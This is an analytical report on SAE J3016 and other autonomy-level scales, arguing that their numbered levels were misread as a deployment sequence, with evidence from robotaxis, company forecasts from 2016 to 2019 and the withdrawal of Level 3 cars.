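# Why autonomy-level frameworks mispredict how automated systems are deployed

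## What autonomy levels are and how they came to be read as a forecast

Autonomy levels, or levels of automation, are numbered classes that describe how a person and a machine divide a task. A typical scale runs from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. Engineers have drawn up such scales for undersea vehicles, aircraft and cars, and more recently for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools over several steps to pursue a goal. The best-known scale, standard J3016 from SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers), sorts driving systems into six levels, numbered 0 to 5.

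Companies, forecasters and lawmakers have often read those numbers as stages. On that reading, cars would move from Level 2, where a human driver supervises, through Level 3, where the driver may look away but must take over on request, to Level 4, where the car needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions. The car market of 2026 did not follow that sequence. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was carrying passengers at Level 4 in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicles News* in September that it was starting to reward riders who combined its trips with public transport. Some carmakers had withdrawn Level 3, which a consumer guide, safe-self-drive.pages.dev's *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Driving Explained (2026 Edition)* (2026), described as "stalling for consumers". Mercedes-Benz had sold a Level 3 system, but Walford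 reported that its new product for Californian drivers in December 2026 was a driver-assistance system that covers a trip from start to finish.

So Level 4 was growing while Level 3, supposedly the step before it, was shrinking. Whether that counts against the levels depends on what they were for, which depends on some fairly exact definitions.

### The driving terms and the six levels

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) follows the Oxford English Dictionary in defining automation as the use of electronic or mechanical devices to replace human labour. It uses "driving automation" more narrowly, for hardware and software that carry out part or all of the driving and keep doing so as events on the road change. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, and conventional cruise control holds a speed without reacting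 to the car ahead, so both are Level 0. The taxonomy avoids the word "autonomous", partly because people apply it to anything from Level 1 to Level 5.

The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It excludes choosing a destination or departure time. The operational domain ("operational design domain" in J3016) is the set of conditions the manufacturer designs a system for, such as road type, area, speed, weather and time of day. One of the committee's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

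Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves its operational domain. Either a person takes over driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a stable stop, which the committee calls a minimal risk condition. For example, if a Level 3 system that drives in motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, it alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over, keeps driving for at least several seconds, and relies on that person to respond. If a Level 4 vehicle has a failure in a city centre, it switches on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and calls for help without relying on a person to take over.

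The six levels follow from who does each of these jobs. The names are those of the 2021 edition.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who handles fallback | Operational domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
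| 2, Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The committee wanted "a very bright line" between Levels 2 and 3, its chair, Barbara Wendling, told SAE International's editors in a 2021 interview. Her example was Super Cruise, a General Motors feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. It does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so it is classed as Level 2, a supervised driving system, and uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. A system at Level 3 or above performs the whole dynamic driving task while engaged and is called an automated driving system.

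Whether a car is Level 3 or Level 4 can depend on what an employee miles away does. Wendling described a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. If the employee steers the car round with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car is Level 3. If the employee sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the car is Level 4, though a passenger might not notice any difference.

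A level applies to a feature rather than to a whole car. One car may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam system at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. According to SAE International, no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, because the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and what it expects of the user. A prototype meant for Level 4 is therefore Level 4 even while a test driver sits at the wheel, ready to intervene. This makes counting Level 4 vehicles an awkward way to track progress, since the count would include both taxis with nobody at the wheel and prototypes that have never driven without a supervisor.

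### Where the scales came from

The idea of autonomy levels is older than the automated car. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on remotely operated undersea vehicles, published a scale of ten levels. At Level 1 the human makes every decision. At higher levels the computer lists options, then suggests one, then acts on its suggestion if the human approves. Above that, it acts unless the human stops it in time, and at Level 10 it decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone. The scale covers who decides and who informs whom, which is not quite what the driving scales describe. Many others have proposed taxonomies of this kind, and *Levels of What?* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) cites a review that covers them from the 1950s onward.

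Legal questions were a major reason that scales for cars appeared in the early 2010s. The German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) set out five classes in a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation, published in English in July 2013. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued five levels, 0 to 4, the same year. SAE published the first J3016 in January 2014, then only as an "information report" (In Compliance Magazine, *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report*). The SAE committee largely adopted the BASt classes and added a sixth, for a system that could drive anywhere a human could. The US Department of Transportation then adopted the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, this made J3016 the de facto global standard.

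SAE International revised the document in September 2016 and June 2018, then produced the April 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. That edition clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote driving and remote assistance. It was also meant to make clear that Levels 0 to 2 are not autonomous, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021). A tenth-anniversary report, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), presents the document's history as a learning process in which a shared technical vocabulary gradually expanded to include human roles.

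SAE International's later revision, *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026), is dated 20 September 2026. It keeps six levels but replaces the short descriptions "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full" with labels that state what the human must do. Level 2, for instance, is now support for steering and speed with continual supervision by the driver. SAE cautions that the labels are not the definitions and that the document is not a safety standard. The new wording seems to me an improvement for this report's purposes, because the old adjectives suggested steady progress towards full automation.

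### Four uses of a level

People have used the levels in four ways, and much of the disagreement about them comes from shifting between those uses.

The committee intended the levels for classification. It wanted to clarify the driver's role, help lawmakers settle the scope of their rules, give engineers a framework for specifications, and provide a stable shorthand. A level can also serve as a design target. Walford reported in August 2026 that PlusAI, a developer of driverless trucks, was aiming for commercial deployment in factory-built Level 4 trucks in 2027, and that it put its "safety case readiness" at 93.4%. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.) Such targets also influence engineering. Novakazi and colleagues cite Smith's 2018 argument that established taxonomies affect how designers think about a system in the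 first place.

A level becomes a predicted stage when someone claims that the industry will reach it after the level below and before the level above. It becomes a legal trigger when a duty or permission depends on it. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that China's first mandatory national safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, applies to Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Some American states also have laws on "autonomous" vehicles that apply roughly from Level 3 upwards.

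The levels can fail in one of these uses without failing in the others. They fail as a classification if competent people cannot agree where a system belongs. They fail as a target if engineers do not reach the intended level, and as a prediction if systems arrive in a different order. As a legal trigger, they can impose duties on systems that do not need them, even when everyone agrees on the level. The robotaxis of 2026 are evidence about how well the levels work as predictions, but have little bearing on how well they classify systems.

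### Section 8.3 and the opposite reading

In Section 8.3 of the 2021 edition, the committee calls the levels nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers are names, like bus route numbers, and don't rank the levels. According to SAE International, the numbering implies no "hierarchy in terms of relative merit, technology sophistication, or order of deployment", and Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2 or 3. The committee also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. Elsewhere it notes that people movers and airport shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades, and that a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather would be much harder to build.

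Taken literally, "nominal" is too strong, because the levels have an order that bus route numbers lack. The committee assigns levels by asking whether the system controls steering or speed, whether it controls both, whether it also watches and responds, whether it also handles fallback, and whether its operational domain has limits. Each yes to the first four questions adds to what the machine does. The committee also implies an order when it writes of "higher levels" and of a Level 5 feature being "demoted" to Level 4. It says its changes to the German classes include distinctions that allow "a step-wise progression through the levels". I think the most sensible interpretation is that the levels rank the machine's share of the driving, but not quality, difficulty or date. A forecaster needs a ranking by date, which is one of the rankings the committee disclaimed.

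Few people read section 8.3 of J3016, and most saw only a row of numbers from 0 to 5, or a picture of one. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) observe that the media and the wider public discuss J3016, as specialists do, but that its language takes no account of this wider audience. SAE first issued its chart in 2016 and later redrew it for consumers. SAE International's article on the new version said this was because the industry was getting closer to producing automated vehicles in volume, which tied a chart of definitions to the industry's progress over time. The redrawn chart did use blue and green to separate systems that need human supervision from those that do not. But when the SAE editors suggested to Wendling that much of the controversy stemmed from the graphic, she conceded that her colleagues had found no correct way to draw the work of watching and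 responding. She also called that work the tough part of the technical challenge, yet the chart's six equal columns make the hardest step look the same size as the others.

Marketing also encouraged people to read the levels as a forecast. Suppliers began to advertise "Level 2-Plus", a name that makes sense only if systems progress from Level 2 to Level 3. Wendling objected that there are "no in-betweens".

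Company roadmaps attached dates to the levels. In July 2016 BMW, Intel and Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, announced a joint plan for automated cars by 2021. They would work towards "eyes off" driving at Level 3 and ultimately "mind off" at Level 4, and they described Level 5, with no driver in the car, as the final stage. Their plan is a clear example of the sequence reading, the belief that systems will be deployed in the order in which the levels are numbered. Not every company planned this way. A month later Ford announced a Level 4 vehicle for ride-hailing, also for 2021, and meant to skip Level 3. Ford used the levels to set a dated target but did not plan to follow their order.

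### What a forecast by levels has to assume

To get from six definitions to a forecast, one has to add premises that the definitions do not contain. There are five of them.

Systems have to fit on a single scale, so that "higher" means one thing. The committee acknowledges that it simplified by collapsing two axes it treats as separate, the division of roles and the operational domain, into one set of levels.

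For the levels to work as a forecast, developers have to take the steps in order. This is more plausible when the operational domain stays the same. A Level 4 system must then do everything a Level 3 system does and also handle its own fallback, so it is harder to build, and a company might reasonably sell the Level 3 system first and learn from it. The argument is weaker when the operational domains differ, as they do between a taxi confined to one city and a private car on any motorway. It also depends on the Level 3 system being worth selling.

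People have to be able to fill the role that each level leaves them. J3016 cannot show whether they can, because it assigns roles according to how the system is designed. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep at the wheel is still, by definition, the person ready to take over, and the car is still classified as Level 3 even though it may no longer be safe.

Reading the levels as a forecast assumes that deployment follows once a level works technically. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through its possible users, is separate from invention and first sale. Even the committee notes that manufacturers may set an operational domain because of revenue or risk management rather than technical limits. Wendling doubted that there was a business case for a privately owned Level 4 car that could drive itself only inside a mapped area.

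Finally, one sector's path has to resemble another's. J3016 covers motor vehicles on public roads and excludes anything that runs only on rails. Yet the idea of levels has spread from undersea vehicles to cars, and some of the scales proposed for AI agents are modelled on the driving levels. A borrowed scale can work well for sorting systems and still carry an expectation about timing that was never true of the sector it came from.

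Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, and the remedy depends on which one fails. For example, a better forecast of sensor prices will not help if drivers cannot stay ready to take over. The following sections test the five assumptions against the record, beginning with the single scale.

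## What one number leaves out

Each driving level combines a system's role with its operational domain, although SAE International calls the two "orthogonal" in section 6 of J3016, meaning that either can change without the other. Adaptive cruise control would be Level 1 whether it worked only at high speeds, only at low speeds or at any speed.

The level number combines the system's role and its domain unevenly. Up to Level 4, the number rises only when the system takes over another part of the driving, however narrow its domain. Between Levels 4 and 5, only the domain changes, from limited to unlimited. A Level 4 service could therefore expand from one car park to every large city in Europe without changing level, and anyone tracking progress by the levels would miss that growth.

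The committee says a full description of anything from Level 1 to Level 4 must include both the level and the operational domain, a pair it calls a "usage specification". By that standard, a forecast of "Level 4 by 2030" is incomplete because it leaves out the operational domain.

A level also leaves out how well a system performs. It reflects the manufacturer's design intent, so under section 8.2 a shortcoming in performance does not automatically change it. A Level 5 feature keeps its level even if it meets a road it cannot handle, as does a Level 3 feature that can stop the car safely by itself in most conditions, but not all. Two Level 3 systems could differ enormously in how often they need help. Because no test produces the level, there is no score to extrapolate over time, as one might with battery prices.

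### Comparing systems on several properties

Suppose each system has four entries instead of one number: the share of the driving task it performs, the breadth of its domain, how long it can run without a person watching, and who handles a failure. System A outranks system B if A is at least equal on all four and better on at least one. This rule, called dominance in mathematics, produces a partial order, which leaves some pairs of systems unranked.

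When two systems share a domain, the levels usually rank them correctly. For example, a Level 4 feature for driving at low speed in dense motorway traffic outranks an otherwise identical Level 3 feature, because it never relies on the driver to bring the car to a safe stop.

Problems arise when the domains differ. The table compares the Level 3 version of that traffic-jam feature with a shuttle and a door-to-door system. The shuttle is based on one of the committee's examples, a driverless vehicle on a set route around a university campus. The door-to-door system is of the same general kind as MB.Drive Assist Pro, the new Mercedes-Benz product that Walford described.

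| | Campus shuttle | Traffic-jam feature | Door-to-door assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE level | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of the driving task | All of it | All of it | Steering and speed |
| Domain | One fixed route | Slow, dense motorway traffic | City streets and motorways |
| Time without a person watching | The whole run | Until the jam clears or the system asks for help | None |
| Who handles failure | The system | A person, after an alert | The driver, at once |

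None of the three systems outranks another. The door-to-door system has the broadest domain but does less of the driving than the other two, so it ranks neither above nor below them. The shuttle handles its own failures, which the traffic-jam feature does not, but the shuttle cannot go on a motorway. Breadth is also hard to put on a scale, because one domain is clearly broader than another only if it contains the other, and a campus and a motorway jam do not overlap. The traffic-jam feature can use more miles of road, but the shuttle may run for more hours of the day.

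Adding up points for each property can force a ranking of the three systems, but the order depends on how much domain counts. Suppose domain is measured in miles of usable road. On domain, unwatched time and failure, the best system gets 3 points, the next 2 and the last 1. On share of the driving, the two systems that do all the driving get 2 points each and the door-to-door system gets 1. If all four properties count equally, the shuttle ranks first with 9 points, followed by the traffic-jam feature with 8 and the door-to-door system with 6. If domain counts two and a half times as much as each of the others, the traffic-jam feature ranks first with 11, and the other two systems have 10.5 each. If domain counts four times as much, the door-to-door system ranks first with 15, followed by the traffic-jam feature with 14 and the shuttle with 12.

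The points are invented, but any single ranking of such systems depends on how much weight each property gets, and the right weights depend on the purpose. A bus company that wants to save on drivers' wages would give the most weight to time the system can run unwatched. A commuter might care more about how much of the journey the system covers. The SAE levels are one such weighting, in which the operating domain matters only if it is unlimited.

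### Use, exposure and risk

A forecaster can still learn from a level what job is left for a person, which affects who would buy the system and why. A Level 4 shuttle does not need a driver on board, so its operator can save the driver's wage, minus whatever it spends on remote staff. A Level 3 car needs someone ready to take over, even if they rarely have to.

A system's autonomy level doesn't indicate how much people will use it. Suppose 50 campus shuttles each drive 40 miles a day, and a million drivers each use a Level 2 system for 10 miles a day. The shuttles cover 2,000 miles and the Level 2 cars cover 10 million. Most of the public's exposure to driving automation would then come from the lower level, and a forecast that tracked only the highest level on sale would miss it.

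A system's expected harm is roughly the miles it drives times crashes per mile times harm per crash. None of these follows from its autonomy level. Crashes per mile depend on the domain and on how well the system and any human supervisor perform, and harm per crash depends heavily on speed. SAE International warns against calling a feature "unsafe" because it falls short of Level 4. PAVE campaigns for public education about automated vehicles, and its post *Safe Autonomy* cautions that a higher level does not necessarily mean a safer vehicle.

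### Schemes with more than one scale

Researchers had moved beyond a single scale well before J3016 existed. They included Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level scale of 1978. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered designers a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each, from fully manual to fully automatic.

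A night-vision display in a car, for example, automates much of the information gathering but none of the steering. A satellite navigation system analyses traffic and picks a route, but leaves the driver to follow it. A single scale does not make clear which of these is more automated, whereas the four-part model gives them different profiles. The model is more complex, though, because ten degrees for each function would produce 10,000 possible profiles, too many to use in a headline or a law.

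The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman criticized the 1978 scale for a different reason, which is that it suggests more automation must mean less human control. He put the two on separate axes, so that a design can be high on both. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, yet the photographer still decides what to photograph and when, and can override the settings. An airbag is also highly automated but gives the driver no control, because it has to act in a fraction of a second. A single scale that treats automation and control as opposites cannot represent a change to a camera that increases both.

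In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues divide autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Early Mars rovers were allowed to do less on their own than they were capable of, because NASA feared a costly mistake and had a large team of engineers manage them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call the opposite error, giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, over-trust. The distinction matters for forecasting because engineers can make a machine more capable, but other people decide how much freedom it gets, so either can change without the other.

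### The case for abandoning levels

In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force advising the US Secretary of Defense recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of these levels and concluded that they were "not particularly helpful" in design. Its main argument was that a mission involves several functions at once, and people and computers may divide each one differently. A military drone might fly itself between waypoints while a person decides where to point the camera, which puts the system at more than one level at the same time.

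This objection applies less to J3016, in which a level describes one feature while it is engaged. But the Defense Science Board task force also described levels being treated as a sequence of development steps, years before carmakers published their dated roadmaps. It said Sheridan's levels were a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but military planners had turned them into development roadmaps, as if each level were harder to achieve than the last. Programmes then aimed for the computer functions that a level seemed to require, and people had to handle whatever those functions didn't cover.

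The task force reported that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft. Data from the Predator drone required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. These numbers are good evidence that removing the pilot from an aircraft does not remove people from the operation. They are weaker evidence against autonomy levels, because the task force also blamed a surge in demand, from an expected 20 patrol orbits to 85 running around the clock, and made no comparison with programmes that had ignored levels.

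Instead of using levels, the task force proposed that designers ask who in the chain of command uses the automation, how the division of work changes between take-off, mission and landing, and what the design sacrifices. For example, an algorithm that is ideal for expected conditions may handle surprises badly. The answers describe a design rather than grade it, so nobody could easily mistake them for a timetable.

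The task force's report prompted Bradshaw and colleagues to write their article, which quotes the report's reasoning at length, so the two works should not count as independent assessments. The article adds seven objections. Several concern design, such as the complaint that levels give engineers too little guidance, and don't matter for forecasting, but two others do. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that levels are not consistently ordinal, because it is often unclear whether one action is "higher" than another, and that autonomy depends on context. A thermostat looks impressively autonomous because its task is so limited, and the campus shuttle is rated Level 4 partly for the same reason.

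In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020), who study how people interact with automation in aviation and military operations, call fatal crashes of partly automated cars a symptom of the levels themselves. In their view, the levels specify "who does what" when the harder problem is "how to work together". They argue that Level 2 puts the driver in the position of someone on a two-person team who wasn't given the instructions, must be ready to finish the job without warning, and will take all the blame if it fails. Engineers automate what they can and leave the driver the remaining tasks, whether or not those tasks make a sensible job.

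Canellas and Haga's argument is persuasive about what a level omits, but less convincing as an explanation of the crashes. "Level 2" doesn't indicate whether the car warns the driver in time or makes its limits clear. But J3016 imposes no design requirements, as they acknowledge, and a carmaker could build a good or a bad partnership between car and driver at the same level. Their charge that the levels describe only the machine also rests largely on the level names, such as "partial driving automation", which SAE replaced in September 2026 with labels for what the human must do. They can, however, cite Sheridan, who wrote in 2018 that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation" and gave the American driving categories as an example of levels unsuited to their context.

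### The case for keeping them

Sheridan's remark appeared in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, where human-factors researchers argued over whether levels were still useful. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with a paper by David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop levels in the 1990s. He defended levels but also criticized them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, a talk reviewing the debate, Kaber (2019) wanted designers to attach more information to each level, including how it affects drivers' performance, workload and awareness in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. He had tried this with the SAE levels, which he noted do not address safety.

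Kaber argued that levels are useful at the concept stage, when they help a team list feasible ways of dividing the work and estimate the consequences. Later, designers need methods that address how people and machines depend on each other, and after launch they need to observe what users really do. This answers part of the teamwork critique, since a first sketch need not include everything the finished design will need.

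Mica Endsley, who developed an influential set of levels with Kaber, took a similar position. According to Kaber, Endsley thought levels were useful but that designers needed a model covering more factors. Endsley's 2017 paper, *From Here to Autonomy*, presents a model that also includes operators' awareness, monitoring and trust. Endsley's slides, *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, show the level of autonomy as one design choice within that model.

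Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended a single measure more directly. He had helped write the four-function model, and he argued that a "degree of automation" derived from it could meet some of Kaber's concerns. This measure combines what is automated with how fully. More automation may help in routine work but leave people less able to cope when it fails, and examining that trade-off makes the measure useful for predicting how operators will perform, though the evidence for this is contested. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, reported a "frustrating discrepancy" between such models' predictions and observations of complex systems in real life.

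Other contributors to the special issue were more critical. According to Kaber's summary, Missy Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems, and Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does a task, when designers also need to know who could do it. Even the defenders claimed only that levels help people design systems or predict how operators will perform. Levels could do either without predicting which systems companies will deploy first.

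A defender of J3016 can also ask what would replace it. Kim and colleagues, in a study from Delft University of Technology, reviewed a range of alternatives and concluded that proposing a clearly better taxonomy is "far from straightforward". Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, uses three modes: assisted, automated and autonomous. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, from the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes two for consumers, "driving" and "riding". These schemes make it clearer what people must do, but they discard even more information about the system. Renaming the existing levels has also proved difficult. One study that Kim and colleagues cite found no ideal wording for Levels 2, 3 and 4, which cause most of the confusion.

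Their own suggestion has two layers. Experts would describe a system's capabilities and domain separately from the human's responsibilities, and the public would see four modes: manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. The division is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. It came mainly from a three-hour workshop with seven experts, all based in Europe, and nobody there tested the new labels on drivers. People might also still read the modes as a sequence without the numbers, because they run from least automation to most.

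SAE International has defended keeping its scheme general. Wendling, the committee's chair, wanted J3016 to stay at a high "Constitution" level while other SAE groups wrote more detailed definitions consistent with it. People who work with the technology already seem to use it this way. Kim and colleagues found that carmakers use levels to set rough goals for a new model, then switch to specific features during development. Policymakers also tend to focus on specific features when they draft detailed rules. The owner's manuals the researchers examined for Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, did not use the levels at all.

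Forecasters could also predict specific deployments instead of levels. The forecast "Level 4 by 2030" would already be true because of a single airport shuttle. A forecast that driverless taxis will carry a million paying passengers a week in at least 20 cities, in rain as well as sunshine, could turn out to be wrong.

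## The order of the levels and the order in which automated cars arrived

Forecasts of automated cars can be wrong about when the cars will arrive, in what order, how widely people will use them, and where development will end. Suppose a carmaker promised in 2016 to sell a Level 3 car for motorways in 2020, a Level 4 car in 2023, and eventually a car that could drive anywhere. If the Level 3 car went on sale in 2024, the company made a date error of four years. If the Level 4 car came first, the company made an order error. If the Level 3 car worked only in slow traffic, or only 100 people could have one, the company made an error of breadth. If the whole industry gave up on cars that drive anywhere, the company was wrong about the end point.

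Missed dates are weak evidence against the levels, because engineers can underestimate a hard problem however they classify it. Wrong predictions about the order in which systems would arrive matter more here, because reading the levels as a sequence means making a claim about order.

Brad Templeton, who worked with Google's self-driving car project in its early days, listed the commercial launches in order in a blog post, *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018). A slow shuttle with no controls for its passengers (Level 4) came first, then Tesla's Autopilot (Level 2), then Audi's claim to be selling Level 3. On that list, Level 2 came before Level 3, but Level 4 came before both, so two of the three pairs of levels are in reverse order.

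A stricter count would leave out slow shuttles and Audi's feature, which never reached a customer. Carmakers were selling Level 2 by the mid-2010s. Waymo opened its driverless taxis in the Phoenix suburbs to the public in October 2020, and Honda leased out the first Level 3 cars in March 2021. On this count, only Levels 3 and 4 arrived out of order, five months apart. Cars that private buyers can own and use have so far followed the order of the levels, with Level 2 first, Level 3 next and Level 4 yet to arrive.

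How badly the levels mispredicted the order of arrival depends on what counts as an arrival. The SAE committee notes that people movers on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades. If those count, the sequence had failed before anyone published the levels. A defender of the levels could reasonably exclude them because a vehicle on its own track is too easy to automate, but would then be conceding that the domain, rather than the level, made it easy.

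The dates of the first launches also understate how poorly the order of the levels predicts deployment. Since 2021, Level 4 taxis have spread while Level 3 cars have mostly disappeared, which was hard to predict from the five-month gap between their first launches.

### Seven forecasts from 2016 to 2019

Each of these companies named a level or described one clearly enough to score.

| Forecast | What the company predicted | What happened | Errors |
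|---|---|---|---|
| Renault-Nissan, January 2016 | Automated driving in one motorway lane in 2016, across several lanes in 2018 and at city intersections in 2020 | Nissan sold supervised single-lane driving in 2016 and supervised multi-lane driving in 2019, but nothing for intersections by 2020 | Date |
| BMW, Intel and Mobileye, July 2016 | Automated cars by 2021, moving from Level 3 to Level 4, with Level 5 as the final stage | BMW launched Level 3 in 2024, after other companies' Level 4 taxis | Date and order; end point not reached |
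| Ford, August 2016 | Level 4 taxis in volume in 2021, skipping Level 3 | Ford's driverless-car partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 | Date and breadth |
| Honda, June 2017 | Level 3 on motorways by 2020, Level 4 in private cars by about 2025 | Honda leased out 100 Level 3 cars for traffic jams in 2021 and had no private Level 4 car by the end of 2025 | Date and breadth |
| Audi, July 2017 | Level 3 in the A8 saloon from 2018 | Audi dropped the feature in 2020 without releasing it | Date |
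| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped funding the taxis in 2024 | Date and breadth |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Supervised taxi rides began in June 2025, and the fleet had about 1,300 vehicles in December 2026 | Date and breadth |

The forecasts in the table are not a random sample. Companies announced dates partly to attract investors and engineers, and people remember the boldest announcements, so the table probably makes forecasters look worse than they were. The general verdict is similar, though. When a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* described them as coming a decade after early predictions of widespread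 automated driving had failed.

All seven companies missed at least one date. Honda came closest, with a Level 3 car that was a few months late. Tesla fell furthest short on fleet size. Its December 2026 fleet was about 0.13% of the million vehicles Elon Musk had promised for 2020.

Only BMW's group and Honda planned to go through Level 3 to Level 4. ERTRAC, a European advisory council on road-transport research, expected the same path, and its 2015 and 2017 roadmaps put Level 3 motorway driving before Level 4 motorway driving. Honda's own products have so far followed this order, since it has sold Level 3 cars but no Level 4 cars. Its plan looks out of order only when compared with other companies' Level 4 taxis.

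Ford, General Motors and Tesla did not plan to follow the order of the levels by selling Level 3 first, but their schedules were still years too optimistic.

The Renault-Nissan plan ranked roads instead of levels. Driving across several motorway lanes includes driving in one, so each step contained the one before. The first two steps arrived in the predicted order, though the second was a year late. One company's plan is thin evidence, but the result fits the idea that steps are easier to order when each domain includes the previous one.

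Several people in the industry had given up on Level 5, the final level, long before the deadlines passed. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told conferences in 2017 that fully self-driving cars had arrived. A year later he doubted that anyone would ever reach Level 5, because he expected some constraint on autonomy to remain. Templeton also doubted it, because each extra road costs money to handle and certify, and the last ones bring in very little revenue.

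### The short commercial life of Level 3

Outside China, carmakers designed nearly every Level 3 system for slow traffic. The top speeds and the outcomes were as follows.

| System | Top speed | Availability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi Traffic Jam Pilot | 60 km/h | Announced for the A8 in 2017 | Abandoned in 2020, before release |
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | 50 km/h | 100 leased Legend saloons in Japan, from March 2021 | Honda ended production of the Legend within about a year |
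| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Germany 60 km/h, later 95 km/h; US 64 km/h | Germany from 2022, California and Nevada from 2023 | Left out of the S-Class unveiled in January 2026 |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 60 km/h | 7 Series in Germany, from 2024 | BMW planned in 2026 to stop offering it |
| Stellantis STLA AutoDrive | 60 km/h | Announced in February 2025 | Shelved before any customer had it |

Audi dropped its plans partly because the legal framework for approving its feature was not ready. UN members adopted international rules for such systems about two months later, in June 2020.

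BMW was expected to be next, having pledged to offer Level 3 in the iX, an electric car due in showrooms in November 2021. In June 2021 it postponed Level 3 to an unspecified date, citing safety, according to Fortune (2021). BMW added the feature to the 7 Series almost three years later.

Mercedes-Benz went furthest. German regulators approved its Drive Pilot system at the end of 2021, and the first American approvals followed in 2023, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (*全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶*, 2026). With the system on, drivers could take their eyes off the road and watch a video. But they could switch it on only in heavy traffic on motorways that Mercedes had mapped in detail, in daylight and good weather. In the US it also needed a vehicle ahead to follow, and drivers had to take over within ten seconds of a request, according to the electric-car site EVMagz.

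The American version worked only up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Mercedes-Benz's press release *La Classe S 2025* (2025) gave a limit of 95 km/h in Germany, which made the system usable in moving traffic as well as in jams. That is still well below normal speeds on a German motorway.

Drive Pilot was also expensive. 快科技 reported prices of €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the US. An American who drove in suitable traffic for 100 hours a year would have paid $25 an hour to look away from the road.

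Mercedes and the journalists who covered its withdrawal from Level 3 gave overlapping reasons. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* listed rising costs, limited usability and supplier changes. EVMagz relayed a report in the German business newspaper Handelsblatt that customer demand did not justify the cost and complexity. Mercedes representatives told the trade magazine WardsAuto that they had reassessed what the system was worth to customers, and that certifying Level 3 state by state in the US was still difficult.

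BMW also retreated from Level 3 in 2026, a year after Stellantis shelved its system. A second article from the Chinese site, 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), attributed Stellantis's decision to cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand. Stellantis said that the technology was available but that no product had reached the market. The article also cited the analysis firm Mobility Global, which thought Level 3 worked in too few places, cost too much and got too little use to make commercial sense.

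The carmakers did not cite drivers' failure to take over as a reason for the 2026 withdrawals, but this doesn't show that Level 3 is safe, because companies have little incentive to volunteer such a reason. The difficulty of taking over may also have contributed to the weak demand, since one way to make the handover manageable is to restrict the system to slow traffic, which makes it less useful.

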